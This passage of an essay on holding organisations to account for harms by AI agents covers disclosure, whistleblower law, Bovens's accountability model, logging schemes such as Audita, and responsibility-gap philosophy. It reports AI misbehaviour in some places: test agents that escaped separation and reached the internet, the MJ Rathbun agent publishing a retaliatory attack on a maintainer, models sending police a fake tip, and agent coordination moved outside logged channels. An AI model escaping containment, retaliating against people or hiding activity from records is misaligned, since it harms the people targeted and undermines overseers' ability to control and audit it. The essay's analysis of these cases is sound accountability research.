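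A bank can tell an applicant that it refused a loan because of two missed payments while keeping secret how it built the program that weighs them. If that was the real reason, the applicant can dispute it, and knowing how the bank trained the program would add little.

The AI Act deals with these separately. The model's developer has the documentation duties, while another article gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when certain high-risk systems help make a decision that significantly affects them. A log of an agent's actions can show what the agent did and when, but not necessarily why. In the clinic's case, a general warning about substitutions before the order would have been more useful than any explanation afterwards, though the child's parents would want the explanation as well.

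### Reasons to disclose and reasons not to

One argument for disclosure is consent, since people cannot accept or refuse a risk they have never heard of. This argument is strong for the clinic, which could have bought a different product or kept a human check on orders. It is weaker for the child and for Hugging Face, because publishing a risk does not obtain the consent of everyone it might affect. The child had no say in the matter, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

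For bystanders, democratic control is the better argument. If individuals cannot refuse a risk, their representatives should be able to decide whether companies may impose it, and those representatives need evidence to decide. Byrne's letter calls for the committee to have "access to evidence that allows us to judge the risks". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* makes a similar case for public visibility. It gives figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. These figures are useful, but Anthropic chose what to measure, and it has so far refused to give Parliament the evidence behind METR's findings.

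Disclosure also lets people learn from failures. Airlines report near misses so that other airlines can avoid repeating them, and AI developers could do the same when a model escapes its test environment. For this purpose, the details have to reach other developers, who may be competitors, and informing the general public matters less.

Companies object that disclosing details of how they develop AI systems would give away trade secrets. White's letter describes the redacted material as commercially sensitive and adds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". For a company that thinks the whole field is moving too fast, this is a safety argument as well as a commercial one. Both arguments would justify the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell which one motivated them. Byrne answers that a reason to keep something from the public is not a reason to keep it from a committee that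 would read it in confidence. This seems right, and it also answers much of the security objection that a detailed account of how a model got past its safeguards could help attackers. Even with confidential sharing, however, every additional reader could leak the material, and voters still have to trust someone else's judgement of it.

Publishing more won't fix information overload, since a warning buried in a long system card is already public. A one-page notice to customers whose agents can spend money might help, but a developer can send one only if it knows how its customers use its system.

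### Seeing a system and being able to govern it

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who study media and technology, made a more fundamental objection in *Seeing without knowing* (2018). Calls for transparency tend to assume that people who can see inside a system can understand it and hold it to account. Ananny and Crawford list ten reasons why this may fail. For example, people who see a problem may have no power to change anything, and an organisation can release so much material that the important parts are hard to find. Seeing the parts of a system is also different from understanding how it behaves. They suggest studying how people, institutions and technology act together, instead of only looking inside the system.

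DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers that training produces. Both companies still score poorly on the Transparency Index, because the weights do not show what data went into the model or how the company tested it.

The July intrusion supports the advice to look across systems. According to Narayan, OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the test, and the agents it meant to keep apart found an unintended way to communicate and then reached the internet together. Even a complete description of the model would have left out how the model, the test and the network fitted together, which was what mattered. Someone would have had to examine the whole arrangement before the test ran.

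Parliament's dispute with Anthropic over the redactions is harder for Ananny and Crawford's argument to explain. Byrne's committee has some power, because it can question witnesses in public and put pressure on ministers, but it lacks the evidence and would struggle to force an American company to hand over documents. METR found the gap between the public and private wording simply by seeing both versions and comparing them.

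New York's law also suggests a way to connect disclosure with enforcement. A large developer has to comply with the safety framework it publishes, and the attorney general can seek a penalty in court if it does not. The weakness is that the developer writes the framework and can later lower its own standard, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Ananny and Crawford are right that disclosure alone does not govern anything, but it is hard to see how a regulator could enforce a framework it had not seen.

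### Whistleblowers

In all of these arrangements, the company decides what to write down and makes the first decision about what to leave out. An employee who goes to the authorities can get round both decisions, provided the company cannot punish or silence them. In 2024 the press reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the terms.

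SB 53 added whistleblower protection to California's Labor Code (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). A developer may not retaliate against employees who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

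The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who came across the same problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The protection does not cover disclosures to the press. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York must rely on that state's general law.

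Two well-known departures in 2026 were more public. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, September 2026) reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson had left OpenAI and called its culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

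Robinson's criticism deserves particular attention because Robinson had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and knew what they included and left out. But "broken" is a judgement that an outsider cannot check. A regulator could investigate a more specific claim, such as a former employee's statement that a named test failed in May and that the report omitted it. From January, New York will require developers to keep the unredacted versions of what they publish, so an investigator could at least compare such a claim with the original. If the company never recorded the failure, the employee's word may be the only evidence.

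## Calling an organisation to account for what its system did

A disclosure or a whistleblower's report achieves little unless somebody can question the company about it and act on the answer. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a paper from the study of public administration, gives a widely used description of that process. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor answers. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

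Bovens was writing about European officials, but the definition is useful for AI companies because it is narrow enough that a company can fail to meet it. A developer that publishes a long system card is transparent but not yet accountable, because no particular body can question it about the contents. The consequences only have to be possible, and they can be as informal as bad publicity. The forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

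### Where each step can fail

In the clinic's case, the health inspectorate is the forum, and it must first decide whom to summon. The agent cannot attend a hearing, and several people contributed to the order. Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands. It can treat the organisation as a single actor, start with whoever is in charge, hold any member answerable for the whole, or judge each person by their own contribution. Bovens considers the last the fairest. But treating the organisation as the actor is probably the most practical when an agent did the damage, since the inspectorate can close the dispensary without first working out which employee was at fault. This approach doesn't help with the developer, which may be in another country and owe the inspectorate no explanation.

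The clinic's director then has to give an explanation. The director may have no idea why the model chose that bottle, but can explain why the clinic let an agent buy medicine without a check. The inspectorate most needs to hear about that, and it is the clinic's own conduct.

The people with the most reason to question an organisation may have no right to an answer. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes how people affected by AI demand explanations and remedies from those in charge, who may comply, offer a partial change, deflect or refuse. The child's parents could write to the developer, but a letter alone would not create the obligation to answer that Bovens's definition requires.

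Judging an organisation also requires a standard to judge it against. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, lists standards as a separate element of accountability and treats accountability as incomplete without them. Singapore's guidance would count against the clinic, but it is voluntary, and an inspectorate elsewhere might have no rule on how closely a clinic must supervise a purchasing agent.

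Finally, an organisation may be penalised without any change to the system that caused the harm. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) argues that a forum's judgement should lead to changes in the AI, because the purpose is to protect people from further harm. If the inspectorate fines the clinic, the model will keep substituting products for all other customers.

### An agent with no identifiable operator

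In February 2026 an open-source project faced a version of this problem in which the actor to be held to account was missing. An agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a popular charting library. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because matplotlib does not allow autonomous agents to contribute.

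The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a blog post accusing the maintainer of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition. Shambaugh described the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) and pointed out that no central company could shut such an agent down. Whoever had set up this agent was responsible in theory, but nobody knew who that was.

The operator came forward about a week later, still anonymously. Shambaugh reproduced the operator's statement in a follow-up to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on The Shamblog. The operator called the agent a "social experiment" and claimed to have supervised it mostly with replies of five to ten words, without ordering or reviewing the post. The agent's personality file included the instruction "Don't stand down". The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single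 company could see everything the agent was doing.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had pretended to be an AI. These are one person's estimates, and he was the target, but they show how much remained uncertain. The public had no logs of the agent's activity outside GitHub, the site that hosts the code.

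An anonymous statement falls well short of Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires the actor to be obliged to explain itself, not free to give whatever explanation it likes. The operator never explained why the agent kept running for six days after the post. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account went quiet, but the operator faced no known consequence beyond criticism of a pseudonym.

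In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) list 20 conditions under which they think accountability becomes unachievable "regardless of effort", and they find 17 of them in the OpenClaw case. By "regardless of effort" they mean that effort fails as long as the arrangement of people, systems and institutions stays the same, and they accept that changing it could make accountability possible. For example, if GitHub had required a verified operator for every agent account, Shambaugh would at least have had someone to complain about.

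Manita and Amari (2026), in *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, compared the AI policies of six open-source organisations as of May 2026. Only matplotlib and LLVM, which makes tools for building software, explicitly dealt with autonomous agents. The other four either assigned responsibility to "the contributor" or focused on licensing, without considering what happens when there is no human contributor.

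The same agent approached SymPy, a mathematics library whose new policy assumed that a person was operating the AI. A discussion on its mailing list concluded that in the agent's case "no human will be held accountable for what it's doing". Manita, one of the study's two authors, proposed an amendment, which SymPy closed without adopting. Manita therefore has an interest in finding this gap in the policy important, although the gap is plain enough from the policy's wording.

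LLVM's rule comes closest to what Bovens describes. Contributors must review what their AI produced, remain fully accountable for it and be able to answer questions about it during review. Matplotlib had the firmest penalties, including bans and reports to GitHub. Its rule kept the agent's code out but could not stop the agent from publishing an attack on a website the project did not control.

### Identifiers, logs and proof of authority

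A forum can find the right actor and check its explanation only if somebody kept suitable records before the harm occurred. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes three measures. With identifiers, people would know that they are dealing with an agent, and which one. Real-time monitoring would flag harmful activity while someone could still stop it, and activity logs would preserve what the agent received and did. Each measure can be more or less intrusive. A complete log of the clinic's agent might help the inspectorate, but it could also expose patient information.

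Chan and colleagues also considered agents that people run themselves, where no single company can monitor everything. Providers of computing power, or of the services an agent uses, could require identification as a condition of access. For MJ Rathbun, GitHub was the obvious service to impose that requirement. The agent already had an account name, so a useful identifier would also have to link the account to a person or company that a forum could reach.

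An identifier does not show what an agent's owner allowed it to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposed extending the standards that let someone log in to one service through another, so that a digital credential would record who authorised the agent and within what limits. The clinic could have issued a credential that covered only named products at named strengths. The wholesaler's software could then have rejected the order for the stronger syrup, and the inspectorate could have seen that the order exceeded the agent's authority.

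The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, and deployers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use, and an agent that restocks a cupboard would probably not qualify. A log that meets the requirement may also be weak evidence. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) points out that ordinary logs exist for fixing bugs and do not prove who wrote an entry or whether any entries are missing. The other side will dispute such logs once money is at stake.

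*Accountability Capture* (2025) uses Bovens's test that a record supports accountability if it helps someone give an account to a forum. By that test, a short entry showing who switched off human approval, and when, is more useful than gigabytes of the agent's internal messages.

### Calculating shares of responsibility

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose going further by calculating each party's responsibility from such records. Their "responsibility tensor" is a grid of scores between 0 and 1, with a score for each combination of a party, a harm and a dimension of responsibility, such as standards or professional practice. For a single harm, the grid is a table of parties against dimensions.

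The calculation starts from causal contribution:

*contribution = probability of the harm as things happened − probability of the harm with that party's decisions neutralised*

A party gets a share of the responsibility only if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and its share should be proportional to its contribution. Each share is a weighted sum of the party's scores, with weights that add up to 1. Any responsibility left over goes to institutions, such as regulators or standards bodies, that could have closed the gap but did not.

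Suppose, using invented numbers, that if the clinic's Friday order were rerun many times, a child would take the wrong dose in 50% of the runs. If the developer had stopped the model from substituting products, the figure would have been 30%, so the developer's contribution is 0.20. If human approval had been switched on, it would have been 10%, so the clinic's contribution is 0.40. Without the nurse's instruction there would have been no order, so the nurse's contribution is 0.50, the largest of the three. But nobody had warned the nurse, while the developer had seen the substitutions in testing and the clinic's manager had seen two wrong orders in the spring.

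| Party | Contribution | Foreseeable? | Standards score | Practice score | Share with weights 0.4 and 0.6 | Share with weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.20 | Yes | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Clinic | 0.40 | Yes | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Nurse | 0.50 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Institutions (remainder) | | | | | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Standards have a weight of 0.4 and practice a weight of 0.6, so the developer's initial share is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30. The clinic's share is twice as large, in line with its contribution. If standards have a weight of 0.8 instead, the developer has the largest share, even though the events are the same.

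Only the probabilities in this example are measurements, and they are rough at best. Hu and colleagues accept that nobody observes causal contribution directly and that investigators would have to estimate it from logs and reruns. Someone also has to choose the comparison. The nurse's contribution may be much smaller if we compare the instruction with a more careful one ("no substitutes") than if we compare it with no instruction.

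Foreseeability depends partly on records, such as a log showing that the manager saw the earlier errors, and partly on a judgement about what a reasonable clinic should have concluded from them. The scores and weights are also value judgements, as Hu and colleagues say of the weights. They want the parties to record the weights before the system goes into use, so that people can dispute them openly. I think this is the most useful part of the proposal, because it is harder to choose convenient weights before anyone knows who would benefit from them.

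The two rules also conflict under the second set of weights, because shares of 0.50 and 0.40 are no longer proportional to contributions of 0.20 and 0.40. Both rules can hold for every set of weights only if the ratio of the developer's value to the clinic's is the same on every dimension, and then the weights do not affect how the two compare. Anyone using the tensor would have to decide which rule takes priority.

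The paper's experiments show that software monitors can often detect early that an agent's run will fail, which could help someone stop it. They don't test the shares. In the paper's worked illustration, a badly aimed search counts against the developer of the search tool, but the illustration gives no numerical shares.

### What Audita found

Audita, the system built by Du and Chen, has had a more direct test. Agents digitally sign every message they send each other and cite the earlier messages they are acting on, and a sealed record makes later tampering detectable. After an accident, Audita excludes commands whose effects never reached the outcome. It then reruns the events with some of the remaining commands removed to see whether the harm would still have occurred. If either of two commands would have been enough to cause the harm, each receives a score of one half. These scores measure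 involvement and need not add up to 1.

Audita separately checks whether each party breached a duty registered in advance. A party that helped cause the harm while fulfilling all its duties counts as involved but not culpable. This is close to how negligence law works, and it would protect the nurse.

In one set of tests, teams of language-model agents solved school mathematics problems, some with deliberately planted faults. Audita's average error in assigning responsibility was 0.159, compared with 0.223 for the best competing method and 0.589 for a language model that read the log and named a culprit. Du and Chen also simulated robot accidents with structures drawn from 42 public accident records. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita assigned no blame, while the language-model judges named a culprit every time, even though they could answer "none".

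The comparison is somewhat biased towards Audita, because Du and Chen defined the right answers using the same theory of causation and duty that Audita applies. The results on tampering are more persuasive. In all 450 attempts, forged entries in an unsigned record shifted blame to an innocent party, while the verdict from the signed record did not change. In another 600 incidents, dishonest insiders made an innocent party a real cause of the harm, but Audita never found that party culpable.

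Audita's advantage depends on being able to rerun events. On 184 existing logs that nobody could rerun, a reduced version identified the responsible agent 41% of the time, while the language-model judges scored between 41% and 51%. Investigators of a real accident will often be unable to rerun it, since a commercial model may not behave identically twice. Audita also misses whatever happens outside the recorded channel. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the agents' coordination out of that channel, Audita could not detect some of the responsibility. This is a practical worry because the agents in the July intrusion communicated by a route that OpenAI had not intended.

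A sceptic could say that these mechanisms record events but don't settle blame. Logs can't determine what the clinic owed its patients, and Audita's own results show that blame often depends on this. When Du and Chen kept the facts constant and changed only the standard of duty, the finding on culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases.

But people often disagree about blame because they disagree about the facts. If the manager denies having seen the earlier wrong orders, a reliable log can settle that, and most people would then agree on whether the manager is to blame. The same log can clear the nurse. If the parties still disagree about the duty itself, the forum has to decide, which is why Bovens makes judgement a separate step. Du and Chen likewise intend their verdicts to serve as evidence for insurers, regulators and courts, not to replace them.

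### Boards, auditors, regulators and courts

A company's board is the forum closest to the events. It can demand any document and dismiss an executive within days. But it may have approved the decision it is now judging, and its members usually have reasons to protect the company. A board is therefore much more useful for correcting a problem quickly than for showing outsiders whether the company behaved badly.

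An outside auditor has more distance and often more technical skill. METR could question Anthropic's account of its own research because METR had seen the private version. Bovens's definition allows voluntary audits and consequences as mild as publicity, so this counts as a weak form of accountability. The company can still decide what the auditor sees and whether to invite it back. Mittelstadt observed that AI developers also have no professional body to answer to.

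A regulator can examine a developer's models without being invited. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer, this is far more serious than the $1 million caps in California and New York. On paper, the Commission meets every part of Bovens's definition, but its powers are only four months old, so it is too early to say how firmly it will use them.

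These powers target model developers. They would not apply to the clinic that switched off human approval, and they would be little help against an anonymous person running an agent at home.

Courts can order both sides to produce evidence and can award compensation, and the child's parents could bring a case without waiting for an official to act. But lawsuits are expensive and slow, and they need a law that fits the case. Bovens calls legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because courts apply detailed standards, but those standards may not exist for autonomous agents. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to provide when an agent acted on its own.

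These forums can reach different verdicts about the same conduct, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. The clinic's board might be satisfied that the manager followed company policy, while a court finds the policy itself careless. This is inconvenient for the clinic but better than leaving the matter to the board alone.

No one can question a company about an incident they have not heard of, so the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's law will normally give them 72 hours.

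The federal government has relied on a warning to AI companies. On 9 October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force told them to report incidents involving their models and repair any harm. Stanciuc reports that the notice followed Anthropic's disclosure that its models had sent police a fake tip during testing. The group wrote that late notification and inadequate repairs "will not be tolerated". Companies that depend on the administration's goodwill may well take the warning seriously, but it is a poor substitute for a deadline and a known penalty.

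Even a strict reporting duty on AI companies would have done little to help Shambaugh. The operator had spread the agent's work across several companies' models, so each company saw only part of it. The operator was best placed to report the incident but stayed anonymous.

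## The argument that no one is responsible

Nobody could hold MJ Rathbun's operator to account because nobody knew who it was. Some philosophers argue that when a machine can learn, there may be no one who deserves the blame for what it does, even if investigators can name everyone involved and have a complete record of events.

### Matthias's argument

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, a short paper published in 2004. Its argument has three premises and a conclusion:

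1. It is fair to blame someone for what a machine does only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over the machine.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict or control its behaviour well enough to meet that condition.
3. The machine itself is not something we can blame.
4. So for some of what learning machines do, there is nobody whom it is fair to blame.

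Matthias takes the requirement of control from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, and supports it with how we treat ordinary tools. If someone burns down their house with a candle they were using normally, they are responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to do that. Operators of more complicated machines learn what to expect from the operating manual, which gives them control. Sometimes nobody has enough control. For example, a NASA technician might steer a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a signal delay of 20 minutes, and lose it in a hole. Matthias thinks nobody is to blame for that loss and that society bears the cost. On this view, blameless accidents already happen, but learning machines will make them much more common.

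The premise about prediction rests on a history of programming in which programmers gradually give up control. They can read a conventional program line by line. An expert system reasons from written rules, and programmers may not know the order in which it applies them, but they can still read and correct each one. A neural network stores what it has learned as a mass of numbers, so people can find out what it will do only by testing it. Some machines keep learning by trial and error after they are sold, so their makers have to let them make mistakes. An autonomous agent acts out of its maker's sight, so the maker may hear of a fault too late to step in.

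One of Matthias's examples is a set of lifts that learn from the traffic in an office tower. An executive waits half an hour on the 34th floor and misses an important meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will fall on average, but could not have predicted or prevented this wait. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be to blame for selling such lifts without a proper warning. The concession seems more important than a footnote suggests, because the manufacturer had full control over the decision to sell.

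In another footnote, Matthias says that a manufacturer may know that 97% of its lifts run within 1% of their best performance, but that this does not guarantee against errors and so does not help assign responsibility. Much of the argument depends on this. If knowing roughly how often a machine will go wrong is enough for blame, then most companies that test their products know enough to be blamed, and many of Matthias's critics start from there.

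Matthias says very little to defend the premise that we cannot blame the machine, because the paper is about the human side of the relationship.

The argument also fits some current systems better than others. Many language models stop changing after training, so the developer in the clinic's case could have tested the same model that later ordered the wrong syrup. No one can do that for lifts that are still learning. For a fixed model, the argument has to rely on how hard it is to read a neural network and to test it in every situation it might meet. These difficulties are real, but they still make it easier to argue that the developer should have known than it would be if the model were still learning.

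Matthias concludes that society must either stop using learning machines or accept a gap "which cannot be bridged by traditional concepts of responsibility ascription". Matthias rejects the first option as unrealistic, because simpler machines cannot handle tasks such as traffic control or automated diagnosis. Requiring an expert to check every decision would often defeat the purpose. For example, one system in the paper looks for lung cancer in places that have no experienced pathologist. Matthias therefore wants morality and the law to find some way of addressing the gap.

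Matthias makes the dilemma look starker than it is by mostly treating moral and legal responsibility together. A society could accept that no one is to blame for a harm and still compensate the victims through strict liability.

### Sparrow on autonomous weapons

For machines that kill in war, Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, chose the option that Matthias thought unrealistic, which is not to use them.

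Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The AI does this deliberately and for reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because of a malfunction or targeting error. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame and rejects each one.

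Programmers are to blame if they designed the system negligently, but they may not have. If the manufacturer warned the military that the system could attack the wrong targets, whoever deployed it anyway accepted the risk. More importantly, a system that learns and makes its own choices may choose something its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming programmers for such a choice to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

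Armed forces usually prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. An officer who orders long-range artillery to fire accepts that some shells will land off target, and is responsible if they do. Sparrow agrees that this works for weapons that are merely unpredictable, including the autonomous weapons that existed in 2007. But if a machine really selects its own targets, the officer's orders influence its decision but don't determine it, and the officer would be taking the blame for a choice that someone or something else made.

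Sparrow argues that the machine cannot be held responsible, because blame makes sense only for something we could punish, and punishment requires the ability to suffer. A machine that could suffer in the relevant way would also have moral claims on us, so sending it to war would no longer spare us the loss of soldiers.

Sparrow argues that a machine could have enough autonomy to excuse its commander but not enough to be responsible itself. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions in battle that their commanders do not fully control, but who don't understand the moral significance of their actions well enough to deserve punishment for them. He expects autonomous weapons to remain in this position for the foreseeable future.

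The comparison with child soldiers shows that the position is possible, but it gives less support to Sparrow's case against blaming the commander. Most people would severely blame an officer who sends children into battle, even if the children chose their own targets. Sparrow could reply that we blame the officer for using children at all, which is a different wrong from the killings. But we could also blame an officer for using a weapon that nobody can control.

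The conclusion about war also needs the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Sparrow argues that we owe our enemies at least this much, and that without it we treat them "like vermin". Because no one meets the conditions for responsibility when an autonomous weapon kills, using such weapons is unethical. The military could still hold the commander responsible, but that would be unfair.

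This extra premise does not carry over easily to civilian life. We usually think a hospital may use a treatment even if nobody will be to blame for some of the deaths it causes. A person could therefore accept everything Sparrow says about weapons and still let an agent order medicine.

### Four gaps in one hiring system

Matthias and Sparrow focus mainly on blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that blame is only one kind of responsibility that can be missing, and that a remedy for one gap may not help with the others.

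Suppose a city buys a system that ranks applicants for bus driver jobs. A private company trained it on the city's hiring decisions from the past ten years. The officials who made those decisions tended to mark down people who had taken time off to care for a relative, and the system has learned to do the same. Goetze's article for the Blog of the APA points out that bias often gets into software this way. The company checked the rankings for bias by sex, ethnicity and age and found none, but no one thought to check for career breaks. An applicant with a perfect driving record and a two-year break comes near the bottom of the list, and the city turns them down.

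The company then adds a tool that accurately shows which details raised or lowered a ranking.

| Gap | What is missing | In the hiring case | After the company adds the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the wrong | The company and the city took reasonable care and did not foresee the fault | Open |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their decisions to others | The recruiter cannot tell the applicant why they ranked so low | Closed |
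| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its conduct to a public forum | The council cannot examine a method that the company keeps secret | Open |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to carry it out | Nobody thinks it is their job to check whom the system turns away | Open |

The recruiter can now tell the applicant that the career break lowered their ranking. But the explanation comes after the rejection and does not show that anyone should have foreseen the problem. It covers one applicant, while the councillors want to know how the system treats all applicants. The recruiter may also just read out the reason and go on to the next file.

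The reverse can also happen. If one of the company's testers had noticed the effect of career breaks and kept quiet to meet a deadline, the tester would deserve blame, so there would be no culpability gap. But without the tool, the recruiter would still have nothing to tell the applicant.

The gaps affect one another over time. If the city keeps using the system unchanged after the tool has shown why applicants with career breaks rank low, it can't excuse the next rejection by saying it didn't know.

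Active responsibility seems to me the most useful of the four to separate out, because the other three concern what happens after a decision has gone wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish people who do not realise they have a duty from people who know it but lack the training or the will to carry it out. A manager at the software company may believe that fairness is the city's business. A recruiter at the city may suspect something is wrong but have no idea how to check, or may be under pressure to fill the posts by Friday. Telling the recruiter to be more careful would not help much in either case.

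### Wanting someone to punish

People who have been harmed often want someone punished, as well as an explanation or compensation. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), the legal philosopher John Danaher argued that robots will increasingly cause harm for which nobody deserves punishment, even though people will want it.

Danaher's argument begins with experiments in which people punish those who break a group's norms, even when they lose something by doing so. Research by Carlsmith and Darley suggests that people mostly punish according to what they think an offender deserves, even when they say their aim is deterrence. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, and people will look for a culprit. But robots probably lack the mental capacities that blame requires. Danaher holds that people deserve punishment only if they intended the harm or were at least reckless or grossly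 negligent, and this will often not be true of the robots' makers. Any blame that remains may be spread very thinly across the large teams that build these machines.

Danaher's demanding standard makes the gap larger. In the version of the clinic's case where the manager had tested the agent for months, the child's parents might want to see the manager prosecuted. Even if a court found the manager somewhat careless, ordinary carelessness would not meet Danaher's standard. Danaher thinks gaps in compensation are fairly easy to fill, for example through insurance funds, but money does not satisfy a wish to see someone punished.

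Someone who believes in punishing only the guilty could object that there is no gap, because if nobody deserves punishment, nobody is escaping punishment they deserve. Danaher accepts this and argues that the problem is a mismatch: people want someone to be punished when nobody can justly be punished. They may pick a scapegoat, or lose faith in courts that fail to find a culprit. Danaher also sees the mismatch as an opportunity for those who would like criminal justice to depend less on retribution.

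Companies could also exploit people's wish to find a culprit. In a 2006 study that Danaher cites, Kim and Hinds found that people held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy, and less responsible when it explained what it was doing. A company might therefore benefit from making its robot seem more autonomous than it is, so that customers blame the robot for a fault the company could have prevented.

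The more fixed these attitudes are, the more serious the retribution gap is. People accept some deaths as accidents, and may learn to see certain machine errors the same way. Danaher acknowledges that intuitions about punishment may vary between cultures and change over time. The evidence that people generally want to punish is also stronger than the evidence that they will still want to after a fair investigation has found nobody at fault.

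### Many hands and predictable software

Matthias oversimplified the contrast with conventional programs. He thought their errors were always the programmer's and that it was fair to hold the programmer responsible, but many programs have more than one programmer, and the people who write a program often do not decide how it is used.

This brings back the problem of many hands, which Thompson (1980) described among government officials. It differs from Matthias's gap, in which nobody has enough knowledge or control, because the knowledge and control may exist but be divided among many people.

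Suppose the city replaces its learning system with a program that rejects anyone who has been out of work for more than 12 months. The program learns nothing, and anyone could easily predict its decisions. A consultant suggested the rule to shorten one unusually long list of applicants. A personnel manager approved it for that list, and a contractor's programmer wrote it into the software. Two years later another manager, who did not know about the rule, used the same software to hire bus drivers, and the recruiter sent out the rejections. Hundreds of good drivers lost the chance of a job, and each of the five people involved can offer a reasonable excuse.

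Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, thinks we should not accept such excuses too readily. For example, the programmer might say that if they had refused, someone else would have written the rule. If that excuse worked for one programmer, it would work for every possible replacement, and nobody would ever be responsible. Ignorance is not always an excuse either. Thompson argues that officials can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake without foreseeing it, if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. The second manager perhaps should have known that old software often contains old rules, and could have asked for a list of them.

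This standard is much easier to meet than the one Matthias applies to the lifts, and under it someone is at least partly to blame in many apparent responsibility gaps. But Thompson thinks some of the problem remains. After an oil spill or a financial crisis, investigators may blame each person for exactly what they did wrong and still find that the harm is far greater than all these faults combined.

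The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s, is a real and much worse case. Its software did not learn, but faults in it caused massive overdoses that injured or killed patients at several hospitals. A hospital physicist, Fritz Hager, worked out how to reproduce one of the faults, so the behaviour was predictable once someone knew what to look for. Computing Cases' *Therac-25*, a teaching resource, treats safety as a property of both the machine and everything around it. Hospitals had failed to report earlier accidents, and reporting them might have prevented later ones. An operator also could not see a patient in trouble because a camera was unplugged. The US Food and Drug Administration then changed its reporting requirements for radiation equipment, according to Ethics Unwrapped.

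The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum discussed the Therac-25 in a 1996 essay on why people so seldom answer for the harm that computers do. Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability:

- Many hands: companies build software in teams, use components written by others, and connect it to other programs and to hardware that may also fail.
- Bugs: people treat errors as a natural hazard of programming, so an error that someone could have prevented looks like bad luck.
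- The computer as scapegoat: once people have blamed the computer, they stop looking for the person behind the decision.
- Ownership without liability: software companies keep the rights to their products but use the terms of sale to disclaim responsibility for the damage they cause.

All of these barriers can arise without machine learning. Nissenbaum returned to them with three co-authors in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which argues that machine learning has made them harder to overcome. Companies now build on models that other companies have trained, so the many hands behind a product include everyone who worked on the model.

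The excuse about bugs has also become more plausible. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a system that detects skin cancer with an expected accuracy of 94%. Its maker can describe any wrong diagnosis as one of the expected 6%. If the system then does much worse than 94% in a real clinic, the maker may call that a bug, when the cause was careless testing. The statistics alone cannot show which errors were unavoidable. Someone has to check whether the maker tested the system on patients like those it would be used on.

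### What greater generality changes

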